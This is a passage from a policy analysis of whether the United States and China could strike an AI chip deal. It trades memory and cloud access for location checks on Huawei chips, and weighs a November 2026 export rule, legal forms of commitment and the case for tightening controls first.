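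When the United States has no longer wanted to be bound by an agreement, it has usually said so. In 2020 it withdrew from the Open Skies Treaty, which let countries fly over each other's territory to observe military activity. The Washington Times (2026) reported that in February 2026 the United States declined to keep observing the limits in New START, its expired nuclear treaty with Russia, and said it was prepared to resume nuclear testing. China's negotiators would have more reason to expect an open American withdrawal than a secret American cluster.

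## Would Beijing believe an American promise?

A deal would commit China for the life of a chip, in return for an American promise that might not last the year. If Beijing agreed to one now, the first Ascend 970s would still be in service in 2033, after two more American presidential elections. The Commerce Department can revise, suspend or revoke an export licence in a day, without notice.

The risk that Washington would break its promise is a moderate argument against location reporting and a very strong one against any off switch. If Washington stopped delivering memory, Beijing could stop the location reports, and would have lost only some secrecy and the cost of the hardware. But if the chips needed foreign permits to run, Washington could break its side of the deal and still have the power to stop them.

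### The rule of November 2026

Chinese companies that cannot buy Nvidia's best chips often rent them in data centres in other countries. On 16 November 2026, three days before Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen, the Commerce Department released a rule to restrict this. Its export control bureau, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), published the text as an interim final rule, which takes effect before the public has commented. BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) came into force on 19 November, the day of the meeting, with these main provisions:

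- Exporters need a licence to send advanced chips to an overseas data centre if they know it will supply a lot of computing power to firms headquartered in China.
- Data centres that already serve such firms have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence or "face future export restrictions".
- Exporters also need a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, unless the buyer or its parent company is American.
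- Foreign factories have fewer ways to show that a chip they make for a Chinese designer is not a restricted AI chip.

The limit for a data centre, or a group of linked ones, is 12 million units of "total processing performance", according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). That measure multiplies a chip's speed, in trillions of operations a second, by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 scores about 15,800, so the limit is roughly 760 H100s. Chinese firms can still rent chips for recommending products or videos, and can still rent chips inside the United States, according to Stan's *China weighs response to new US AI chip curbs* (2026).

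The rule puts at risk much of the computing power that Chinese firms rent abroad, which ChinaTalk estimated at about a million H100-equivalents. Companies acted before the February deadline, according to *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026). Within two weeks of the rule taking effect, Dell and Supermicro had reportedly told customers in Southeast Asia that they could not ship servers already on order. Data centre operators with Chinese tenants were reportedly trying to sell their Nvidia chips, and banks had put related loans on hold. The law firm Morrison Foerster says the rule also contains contestable claims about the legal status of earlier rentals. A Chinese tenant could lose its computing power and also learn that Washington doubted its right to rent it in the first place.

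Beijing protested against the rule on 17 November. Foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun said it went against the two sides' common understandings, according to Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026). The commerce ministry said the rule departed from the consensus between the two leaders and promised countermeasures if Washington persisted, according to Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026).

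China extended its suspension of the ban on selling gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States by two months. The suspension was due to end on 27 November, so Beijing's easiest countermeasure would have been to do nothing and let the ban return. The Shenzhen meeting also went ahead, though it produced no new agreement on tariffs, rare earths or advanced technology, according to EconoTimes' *Trump-Xi-Putin Shenzhen Summit Leaves Tariffs And Chip Controls Unresolved* (2026).

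The two governments disagree about whether Washington broke a promise. Stan, citing Bloomberg, describes an unwritten bargain in which Washington holds off on new technology controls and China keeps minerals flowing. BIS calls the disputed control "a logical extension of existing controls", which suggests that American officials do not consider it new. A chip agreement would need to define in writing what counts as a new control, or the two sides could have the same argument every few months.

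The other two Trump-Xi meetings of 2026 also came shortly before American measures that China protested against.

| Meeting | American measure | Timing |
|---|---|---|
| Beijing, May | Commerce Department move to close chip "regulatory loopholes" | By 4 June |
| Washington, September | Order that federal civilian agencies stop using Chinese AI | By 20 October |
| Shenzhen, 19 November | Rule on overseas data centres | Released 16 November |

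The first two protests appear in Global Times' *China urges US to correct erroneous practices* (2026) and Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. sanctions on Chinese AI companies* (2026). Agencies often work on such measures for months, so the timing doesn't show bad faith. But a Chinese official could reasonably conclude that a friendly summit does not restrain the agencies that write the rules.

### Who can commit Washington?

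The Commerce Department issued the November rule, but BIS (2026) announced that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council had written it and directed its release. The week before, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had said that Commerce was late to restrict Nvidia's exports to Megaspeed, a Singapore company suspected of diverting chips to China. According to ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026), Trump suggested that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick might have delayed to avoid a "blow up" with Beijing, and said he understood both sides. Commerce blacklisted Megaspeed on 23 November, four days after the Shenzhen meeting.

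Because Bessent also leads the talks with China, Beijing could take the rule as a sign that he can make Commerce do what he promises. It could equally conclude that he will tighten controls during negotiations.

Domestic politics also influenced the timing. *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole* (Dille, 2026) called the rule the first policy response to the scandal over Jensen Huang, who had just resigned as Nvidia's chief executive over his ties to Megaspeed's former head. The scandal was about alleged smuggling to China, so Beijing was connected to it, but it could not have foreseen Huang's resignation.

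Congress wants stricter controls than the administration does. The House has passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would bring cloud computing explicitly under export control law. The Senate is considering the bills on chip tracking and chipmaking tools, and one that would let Congress review licences for AI chip sales to China. *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (Tang and Tran, 2026) notes that Congress was moving to restrict cloud rentals just as Commerce reopened sales of the H200. It argues that Washington has not decided whether to cap China's abilities, slow their growth or merely shape how they develop. If that is right, Beijing cannot know whether complying with a deal would bring lasting relief.

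The Democrats won control of Congress on 3 November and take over in January. Their leaders called the result a rebuke of corruption around Trump and of an overly powerful technology lobby, according to Rhodium Group. They would probably examine any chip deal with China very critically. But if a Democratic Congress endorsed a Republican president's deal, Beijing would have much more reason to believe it would survive the 2028 election.

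### Licence, statute or treaty

American law offers several ways to make a promise, and the ones that are easiest to make are also the easiest to break.

| Form | Who has to agree | Who can end it | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Licence or agency rule | Commerce Department | The department, without notice | The H20, which it banned and then allowed within months |
| Executive agreement | President | Any later president | Iran nuclear deal, 2015 to 2018 |
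| Statute | Both houses and the president | A later statute | China's normal trade status, since 2000 |
| Treaty | President and two-thirds of the Senate | In practice, the president alone | Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, which the US left in 2002 |

Under the export control law of 2018, Commerce can change its rules without prior public notice. The Bureau of Industry and Security cited that power when it extended the suspension of the affiliates rule to January, and could use it to end a concession to China overnight. The Biden administration published the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing scheme for AI chips, in January 2025. Four months later, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the scheme, and the November rule formally cancelled it.

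China was a party to the 2015 Iran nuclear deal, in which Iran accepted inspections and limits on its nuclear programme in return for sanctions relief. Barack Obama did not submit the deal to the Senate as a treaty, and Donald Trump withdrew from it in 2018, even though the IAEA was reporting that Iran was keeping to the limits. Chinese negotiators would see an uncomfortable similarity in a deal that traded inspection of their chips for relief from export controls.

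A statute would be firmer, because Congress would have to pass another law to repeal it. But a statute protects only what it covers. In 2000, Congress gave China permanent normal trade relations, which ended an annual vote on its tariff treatment. China still has that status, but Washington used other laws to impose the tariffs of April 2025.

Treaties are the hardest international agreements for the United States to make, but a president can leave them almost as easily as the others. Beijing once benefited from this. When Jimmy Carter recognised the People's Republic, he ended the American defence treaty with Taiwan without asking the Senate. Senators sued, and the Supreme Court dismissed the case in 1979.

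### Making the promise firmer

Washington could deliver high-bandwidth memory (HBM) before the features go live. It would have no legal means of recovering memory that had already reached Huawei, so Beijing would hardly have to rely on an American promise. Commerce could license the shipment quickly, unless Congress had passed the bill giving itself the power to review chip licences and extended it to memory. The November rule leaves HBM out of its provision on changes of use, and Washington could hardly enforce that provision inside China. The rule might still worry Beijing, because it requires a new licence when a chip's use changes after export, even if the current holder had no part in the original sale. Washington would bear the risk that Beijing didn't follow through, and could limit it by keeping the first delivery small.

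A third party could hold the next deliveries. In 1981, Iran released its American hostages after the United States moved about $8 billion of Iranian assets into an account at the Bank of England. The money was released once Algeria certified that the hostages had left. A custodian could hold 1 million stacks of HBM, equal to six months of the illustrative deliveries, in the same way. The stacks would go to China if Washington stopped supplying without a finding that China had cheated, and back to the supplier if inspectors found a violation.

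American export rules would still apply to the memory in the custodian's warehouse. BIS warns that countries tolerating evasion of the November rule could face import restrictions and new licence requirements, so Beijing would doubt that Singapore or Switzerland would release the stacks against Washington's wishes. A sealed warehouse in China would solve that problem, but China could break the seals. Huawei and Nvidia would both be short of memory while 1 million stacks sat unused, whichever country held them.

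Congress could pass a law that authorised named exports for a fixed period and stopped Commerce from revoking the licences unless inspectors reported a violation. The law would also have to limit the president's emergency powers, which allow him to block trade with a foreign country. Such a law would be the most convincing American promise, but it would need 60 votes in the Senate to overcome a filibuster, and both parties want tighter controls. Passing it might become possible if the governance features had already worked in a trial.

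Long-term contracts with SK Hynix or ASML would give Beijing a commercial partner that wanted the deal to last. But supply contracts usually excuse a company when a government forbids the sale, and the servers stuck in Southeast Asia show that an existing order offers little protection when the rules change. The contract could require the supplier to pay a penalty anyway. No supplier would accept that risk unless Washington agreed to cover it, and Congress would have to approve the money. The South Korean or Dutch government's consent would also matter, as it does for the tools themselves.

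The agreement could also return both sides automatically to the old terms if either defaulted. For example, if a delivery was more than 30 days late, China could stop reporting without having to prove anything, and if reports stopped, the licences would expire. This is legally simple for Washington because Commerce can write conditions and expiry dates into a licence. The arrangement would free China from a one-sided obligation but would not replace the undelivered memory.

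Beijing also has a mixed view of automatic clauses. The Iran deal let any participant restore UN sanctions unless the Security Council voted to keep them lifted, so no veto could block their return. Britain, France and Germany used the clause in 2025, and China refused to recognise the restored sanctions. Beijing would probably accept automatic release from its own duties much more readily than an automatic penalty.

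### China has changed its terms too

American officials could fairly reply that China's promises are no more reliable. Beijing introduced rare-earth controls in October 2025. In October 2026, three weeks after Xi visited the White House, it proposed adding 40 technologies, 23 of them in AI, to its export control list. Token Runner's *Beijing's Turn* (2026) reports that the draft would ban exports of 14 and require a licence for 26. China was also behind on a pledge to buy $17 billion of farm goods other than soybeans, according to ChinaTechNews' *Five key takeaways from Trump's summit with Xi Jinping in Washington* (2026). Tang and Tran write that Chinese officials reportedly let some companies import foreign chips only if they also bought a minimum amount of Chinese ones.

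The two governments are unreliable in different ways. Xi does not face an election, so his promises could outlast an American president's, but no court or legislature can make him keep them. However, neither side needs to trust the other much if they exchange small concessions repeatedly.

Suppose that each quarter Washington delivers memory that is worth 10 units to China and costs the United States 3. China sends reports that are worth 7 to Washington and cost China 4. Each quarter, China gains 6 and the United States gains 4. These numbers are invented. If *w* is the chance that the exchange survives from one quarter to the next, each side can expect *w*/(1 − *w*) more quarters. If Washington took the reports and withheld the memory, it would save 3 but lose 4 in every later quarter. Cheating would not pay as long as

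4 × *w*/(1 − *w*) > 3

which is true whenever *w* is above 43 percent. For China, which would save 4 and lose 6, the threshold is 40 percent. If the two sides exchanged everything in one step, neither would have any future gains to lose.

Small steps work less well for the chip itself, because Huawei cannot redesign its security hardware a little each quarter. Suppose the redesign costs China 30 units at the start. China would break even at a *w* of 80 percent if deliveries began immediately. It would need about 91 percent if they began only when the new chips appeared two years later, because the deal might collapse before China received anything. Early deliveries would therefore do more than a promise to persuade Beijing to order the redesign.

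## Would tighter export controls work better than an offer?

If neither government trusts the other's promises, Washington could skip the offer and tighten its export controls instead. Some supporters of this approach still want a deal with China eventually. They think a wider American lead in AI would make Beijing more willing to sign one and more careful about breaking it.

### The case for pressure first

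McGuire, in *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China*, made this case shortly before the Beijing summit of May 2026. He led American policy on AI and China in Joe Biden's National Security Council and had earlier worked on Russian arms control at the State Department. His argument has six steps:

1. Both countries would suffer if a terrorist used AI to make a biological weapon, so in the long run they need to cooperate.
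2. Beijing worries more about falling further behind. Its models are about eight months behind the best American ones, and it thinks it can catch up.
3. As long as it thinks so, it will refuse limits that would stop it. It will also use safety talks to seek technology, as he believes it did in Geneva in 2024.
4. Concessions on chips would help China catch up.
5. Washington should therefore close the gaps in its controls, which could widen the lead to 18 or 24 months.
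6. China would then fear American AI enough to want limits on it. It would also be more likely to comply, because superior American models would make cheating easier to detect and punish.

In the meantime he would hold narrow talks on safety and keep export controls off the agenda. He thinks it would be reckless either to let China catch up or to wait for a disaster to change its mind.

McGuire says AI models' hacking abilities double every four months. At that rate, a lead of eight months means models four times as capable at hacking, 18 months about 23 times, and 24 months 64 times. That explains why he calls two years an eternity in AI, though the rate may not last.

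McGuire's second step also fits the earlier point that China gives up less by accepting a freeze once it has nearly caught up. It would also give up little if the race looked lost, and he thinks China is now between those two positions.

The last step is the weakest. A two-year lead would give the United States even less reason to accept the limits on its own AI that he expects China to bargain for. He also says any agreement made now would be impossible to verify. If that is because the technology is immature, a wider lead will not solve the problem, and if engineers can solve it, they could start now.

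His Cold War example is also mixed evidence. He notes that Washington and Moscow reached their first real nuclear agreements in 1963, nine months after the Cuban Missile Crisis. Those agreements set up a hotline and restricted testing. The Soviet Union had far fewer weapons than the United States in 1962 and responded by building more. The two governments did not limit their arsenals until 1972, when the Soviet Union had roughly caught up. China would find it harder to catch up because it depends on foreign chips and tools, but the Soviet example is a reason to doubt that a country far behind will accept limits.

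### What Rhodium Group's scenarios assume

Rhodium Group compared two American policies in December 2026. It divided the computing power installed in the United States by all the computing power Chinese firms can use, including what they rent abroad.

The transactional policy and strict enforcement both require Washington to stop smuggling and unregulated rentals. Under the transactional policy, Trump lets Chinese firms rent American AI chips, but only through the large American cloud companies. Under strict enforcement, Washington restricts rentals and withdraws the licences for H200 sales, so the comparison is mostly about whether China gets legal access. Each policy has two scenarios, one in which China expands its chip production and one in which it does not.

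The gaps below come from Rhodium. The Chinese totals are calculated from those gaps, assuming for simplicity that the American total is 100 units in every case.

| Policy | Gap in 2027 | Gap in 2030, slow Chinese production | Gap in 2030, fast Chinese production |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transactional | 7 times | 5 times | 3 times |
| Strict enforcement | 12 times | 17 times | 5 times |
| *Chinese total, transactional* | *14 units* | *20 units* | *33 units* |
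| *Chinese total, strict* | *8 units* | *6 units* | *20 units* |

Strict enforcement would double the gap in 2027, which would otherwise be about 6 times. After that, Chinese production matters most, because strict enforcement leaves Chinese firms with few other sources of new chips.

Analysts disagree about which version is more likely. McGuire's earlier analysis for the Council on Foreign Relations expected Huawei's output to fall from 4 percent of Nvidia's in 2026 to 2 percent in 2027, even if Huawei doubled its chip production. Hudson Institute scholar David Feith expects the power of Nvidia's best chips to rise from 5–8 times that of Huawei's to as much as 17 times by 2027. In *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, a summary of Epoch AI's research, Somala and Bye (2026) agree that Huawei is unlikely to catch up by 2030 but expect it to improve substantially. If memory remains Huawei's main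 constraint, CXMT's expected growth makes the faster version more plausible.

### Do controls speed up Chinese chipmaking?

Critics of tight controls argue that they push China to replace American technology sooner. They also argue, according to an Asia Society summary, that broad restrictions weaken American firms and split global research without measurably improving security. Nvidia's Jensen Huang adds that controls remove the chance to keep China dependent on American chips.

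Rhodium's figures allow a rough test of the first objection. If the critics are completely right, strict enforcement causes fast Chinese production and the transactional policy would have kept it slow. The gap in computing power in 2030 would then be 5 times under either policy. If the controls have no effect on production, strict enforcement leaves Washington further ahead whether Chinese production is fast or slow. Strict enforcement therefore does at least as well by 2030 in both cases, judged on computing power alone.

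But the 5-fold gap under the transactional policy would be better for Washington than the one under strict enforcement. Under the transactional policy, much of China's computing power would be in American-run data centres, where the cloud companies could monitor it and Washington could cut it off. Under strict enforcement, nearly all of it would be on Chinese chips that no outsider could check. China's factories would also be better placed to keep growing after 2030 under strict enforcement.

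Beijing's behaviour suggests that it wants self-reliance whatever Washington does. An April 2026 analysis in Inside Retail reported that China had banned foreign AI chips from state-funded data centres during the trade truce. *China drafts $295 billion plan to build national AI data center grid* (James, 2026) described a draft plan in June for a network that would use 80 percent Chinese chips. Washington was allowing H200 sales at the time, so the plan was hardly a reaction to a new restriction, although earlier ones surely contributed. Chinese companies respond to restrictions more directly, and they shifted to domestic chips after the November rule. But more orders won't produce many more Ascend chips while Huawei lacks memory.

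Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) raises a different objection, that chips are becoming a weaker chokepoint. Smugglers evade the controls, developers get more from each chip through better algorithms, and countries benefit from putting smaller models to wide use. Its main example is DeepSeek, which released a highly competitive model at a much lower price than American companies charged. It concedes that the controls limit Chinese firms' computing power. American laboratories can use better algorithms too, so better algorithms do not necessarily close the gap.

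If algorithms did make chips much less important, the case for both export controls and a bargain over governance features would be weaker, because a small unchecked cluster could do more. Chatham House would add other controls, such as limits on queries to advanced models and identity checks on cloud customers. These could restrict Chinese use of American models but not a Chinese model running on Ascend chips.

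Stricter enforcement could still make a big difference by slowing the arrival of more chips, though it cannot recover those already in China. Nanos and colleagues estimate that restricted Nvidia chips using more than 1.5 gigawatts of power have ended up there. At roughly a kilowatt each, that is about 1.5 million H100-equivalents, more than Huawei will make this year and more than ChinaTalk's count of foreign chips in China. Since the November rule, Nvidia has reportedly told its manufacturing partners to stop shipping AI servers to four Southeast Asian countries.

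### How Chinese commentators see it

Amodei made a similar proposal in a September essay, which asked American companies to slow down and Washington to keep chips and chipmaking equipment from China. China's commerce ministry called the proposal "further proof that the US is pursuing technological hegemony in AI", according to Stan (2026), in *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*.

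The Global Times, a state newspaper, also interviewed three researchers. Xiang Ligang, who comments on technology policy, said Amodei accepted that slowing AI would eventually require China's cooperation but wanted to slow China down with restrictions. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University noted that Anthropic competes with Chinese open-source models. That competition does give Anthropic a commercial interest in its policy position, which is that democracies should not make it easier for the Chinese Communist Party to catch up. Liu Shaoshan, who directs robotics research at a Shenzhen institute, said that describing AI as decisive for national security turns an AI company into "strategic infrastructure".

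A state newspaper chose these voices, so they are better evidence of the public line than of private opinion. But Xiang's objection also applies to McGuire's plan. If Washington's stated aim is the widest possible lead, Chinese officials have little reason to think accepting limits would end the pressure.

### When would an offer be worth most?

Rhodium projects that legal access to American chips would give Chinese firms about 1.7 times as much computing power in 2027 as they would have under strict enforcement. In 2030 the ratio would be 3.4 if Chinese production grows slowly, and still about 1.7 if it grows quickly. If Washington waited, an offer of rented chips would therefore keep its value to China and might double in value, which supports McGuire.

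Memory and tool servicing are different. Both should lose value as Chinese suppliers improve, so an offer based on either should come early.

Washington's incentives to make a deal also change over time. If China's production grew slowly and the gap reached 17-fold, Beijing would want the offer most, but American officials would have to give up a very large lead to monitor a small amount of Chinese computing. If the gap fell to 5-fold, they would have more reason to want checks but less to offer in return.

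Waiting also affects the hardware. If the controls were very successful and Chinese models improved at half the American speed from now on, the lead would grow by half a month every month, from 8 months now to 18 in July 2028 and 24 in July 2029. Even if Chinese progress stopped completely, the lead wouldn't reach 18 months until about September 2027. Applying pressure first and negotiating later would therefore probably be too late to influence the design of the Ascend 970, and inspectors would eventually face several more years of chips without governance features.

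Mark Beall, a former Pentagon AI official, argued in Townhall (2026) that the Geneva talks had failed because Washington lacked leverage, but that it now had enough. He wanted the May summit to produce a one-sentence statement on shared AI risk, and each side to name an official to work on coordination. China Focus' *The Window Before the Workarounds* gives a reason to use leverage early. Supply chains rerouted around American tariffs, which weakened the pressure on China.

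The choice between tighter controls and an offer also depends on how quickly AI can improve itself. Rhodium Group describes a dispute over whether AI that builds its own successors would give the first country to develop it a decisive lead or only a gradual advantage. If the lead would be decisive and the technology is months away, Washington gains most by tightening controls immediately, and a negotiation in 2029 would come too late. If the advantage would be gradual, Washington has time to negotiate, and the risk of its leverage fading matters more.

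### Relief only as part of a signed deal

Washington could combine the two approaches by keeping its controls tight and relaxing them only when China signs and carries out an agreement. *How to Make an AI Deal With China* (Salib and Goldstein, 2026) argues that China will not accept a deal that leaves it permanently second. Salib and Goldstein would use the threat of throttling China's progress to get a deal that limits both countries.

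*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes a permanent version called the Secure Chips Agreement. Members would restrict exports of the best AI chips to countries outside it, but any country that signed verifiable commitments and passed inspection could buy large quantities. This makes the agreement look less like a punishment designed for China, but Beijing would need to believe that the inspectors were independent of Washington.

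So far Washington has relaxed controls for money instead. In 2025 Trump asked Nvidia for 20 percent of its revenue from Chinese sales and settled for 15, according to Bauerle Danzman's *A Strategy of Extraction* (2026). FDD's *Rolling Back Export Controls, U.S. Offers China Powerful AI Chips* (2025) calls the later H200 arrangement a "pay-to-play scheme". IFP (2026) estimated that the H200 rule could allow up to a million chips, about four times the computing power that China could produce for itself this year. On Epoch AI's higher estimate of Huawei's output, those chips would equal slightly more than one year's production. Either way, the concession was large, and Washington did not ask for checks on Chinese chips in return. Beijing would have little reason to offer governance features in exchange for relief if it expected Nvidia to obtain the same relief by lobbying.

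The November rule has given Washington something new to trade. For example, Washington could license American cloud companies to rent up to 250,000 H100-equivalents to Chinese firms in the first quarter of an agreement. It could then raise the limit by 250,000 each quarter, up to the million that ChinaTalk estimates Chinese firms rented before the rule, as long as outsiders confirmed location checks on new Ascend chips. The cloud companies would see how much each customer used, and Washington could cut off access within a day. But Chinese negotiators could object that Washington was offering to return access it had just taken away and could take away again.

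Beijing can also retaliate, and McGuire does not discuss what would happen if it cut off rare earths. Rhodium Group thinks fear of retaliation will probably keep Washington from committing to either policy. In that case, China would continue towards self-reliance, and Washington would have neither a much wider lead nor an agreement.

### Evidence that would separate the two views

Some of the disagreement should become clearer over the next two years.

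| What to watch | Would support pressure first | Would support an earlier offer |
|---|---|---|
| Lag of the best Chinese models at the end of 2027 | Well over a year | Still about eight or nine months |
| Chinese memory production | Yields stay low and expansion slips | CXMT reaches about 100,000 HBM wafers a month by late 2028 |
| Beijing's response to the November rule | It proposes checks in return for relief | It restores mineral controls and offers nothing |

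The first is still hard to judge. *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) reported in late November that Chinese models might fall up to nine months behind, close to McGuire's figure of eight months in May. But Chinese developers had trained those models before the new rule took effect.

The main part of McGuire's argument is about what Beijing would do once it was far behind, so even a much wider lead would not prove it. Beijing's response to the rule is a more direct test. So far it has protested, but it has not cut off minerals or publicly offered any checks on its chips. The next date to watch is 17 February 2027, when data centres with Chinese customers need their licences. Chinese companies will then know how much computing power they have lost, and their government will have a stronger reason to ask for it back.
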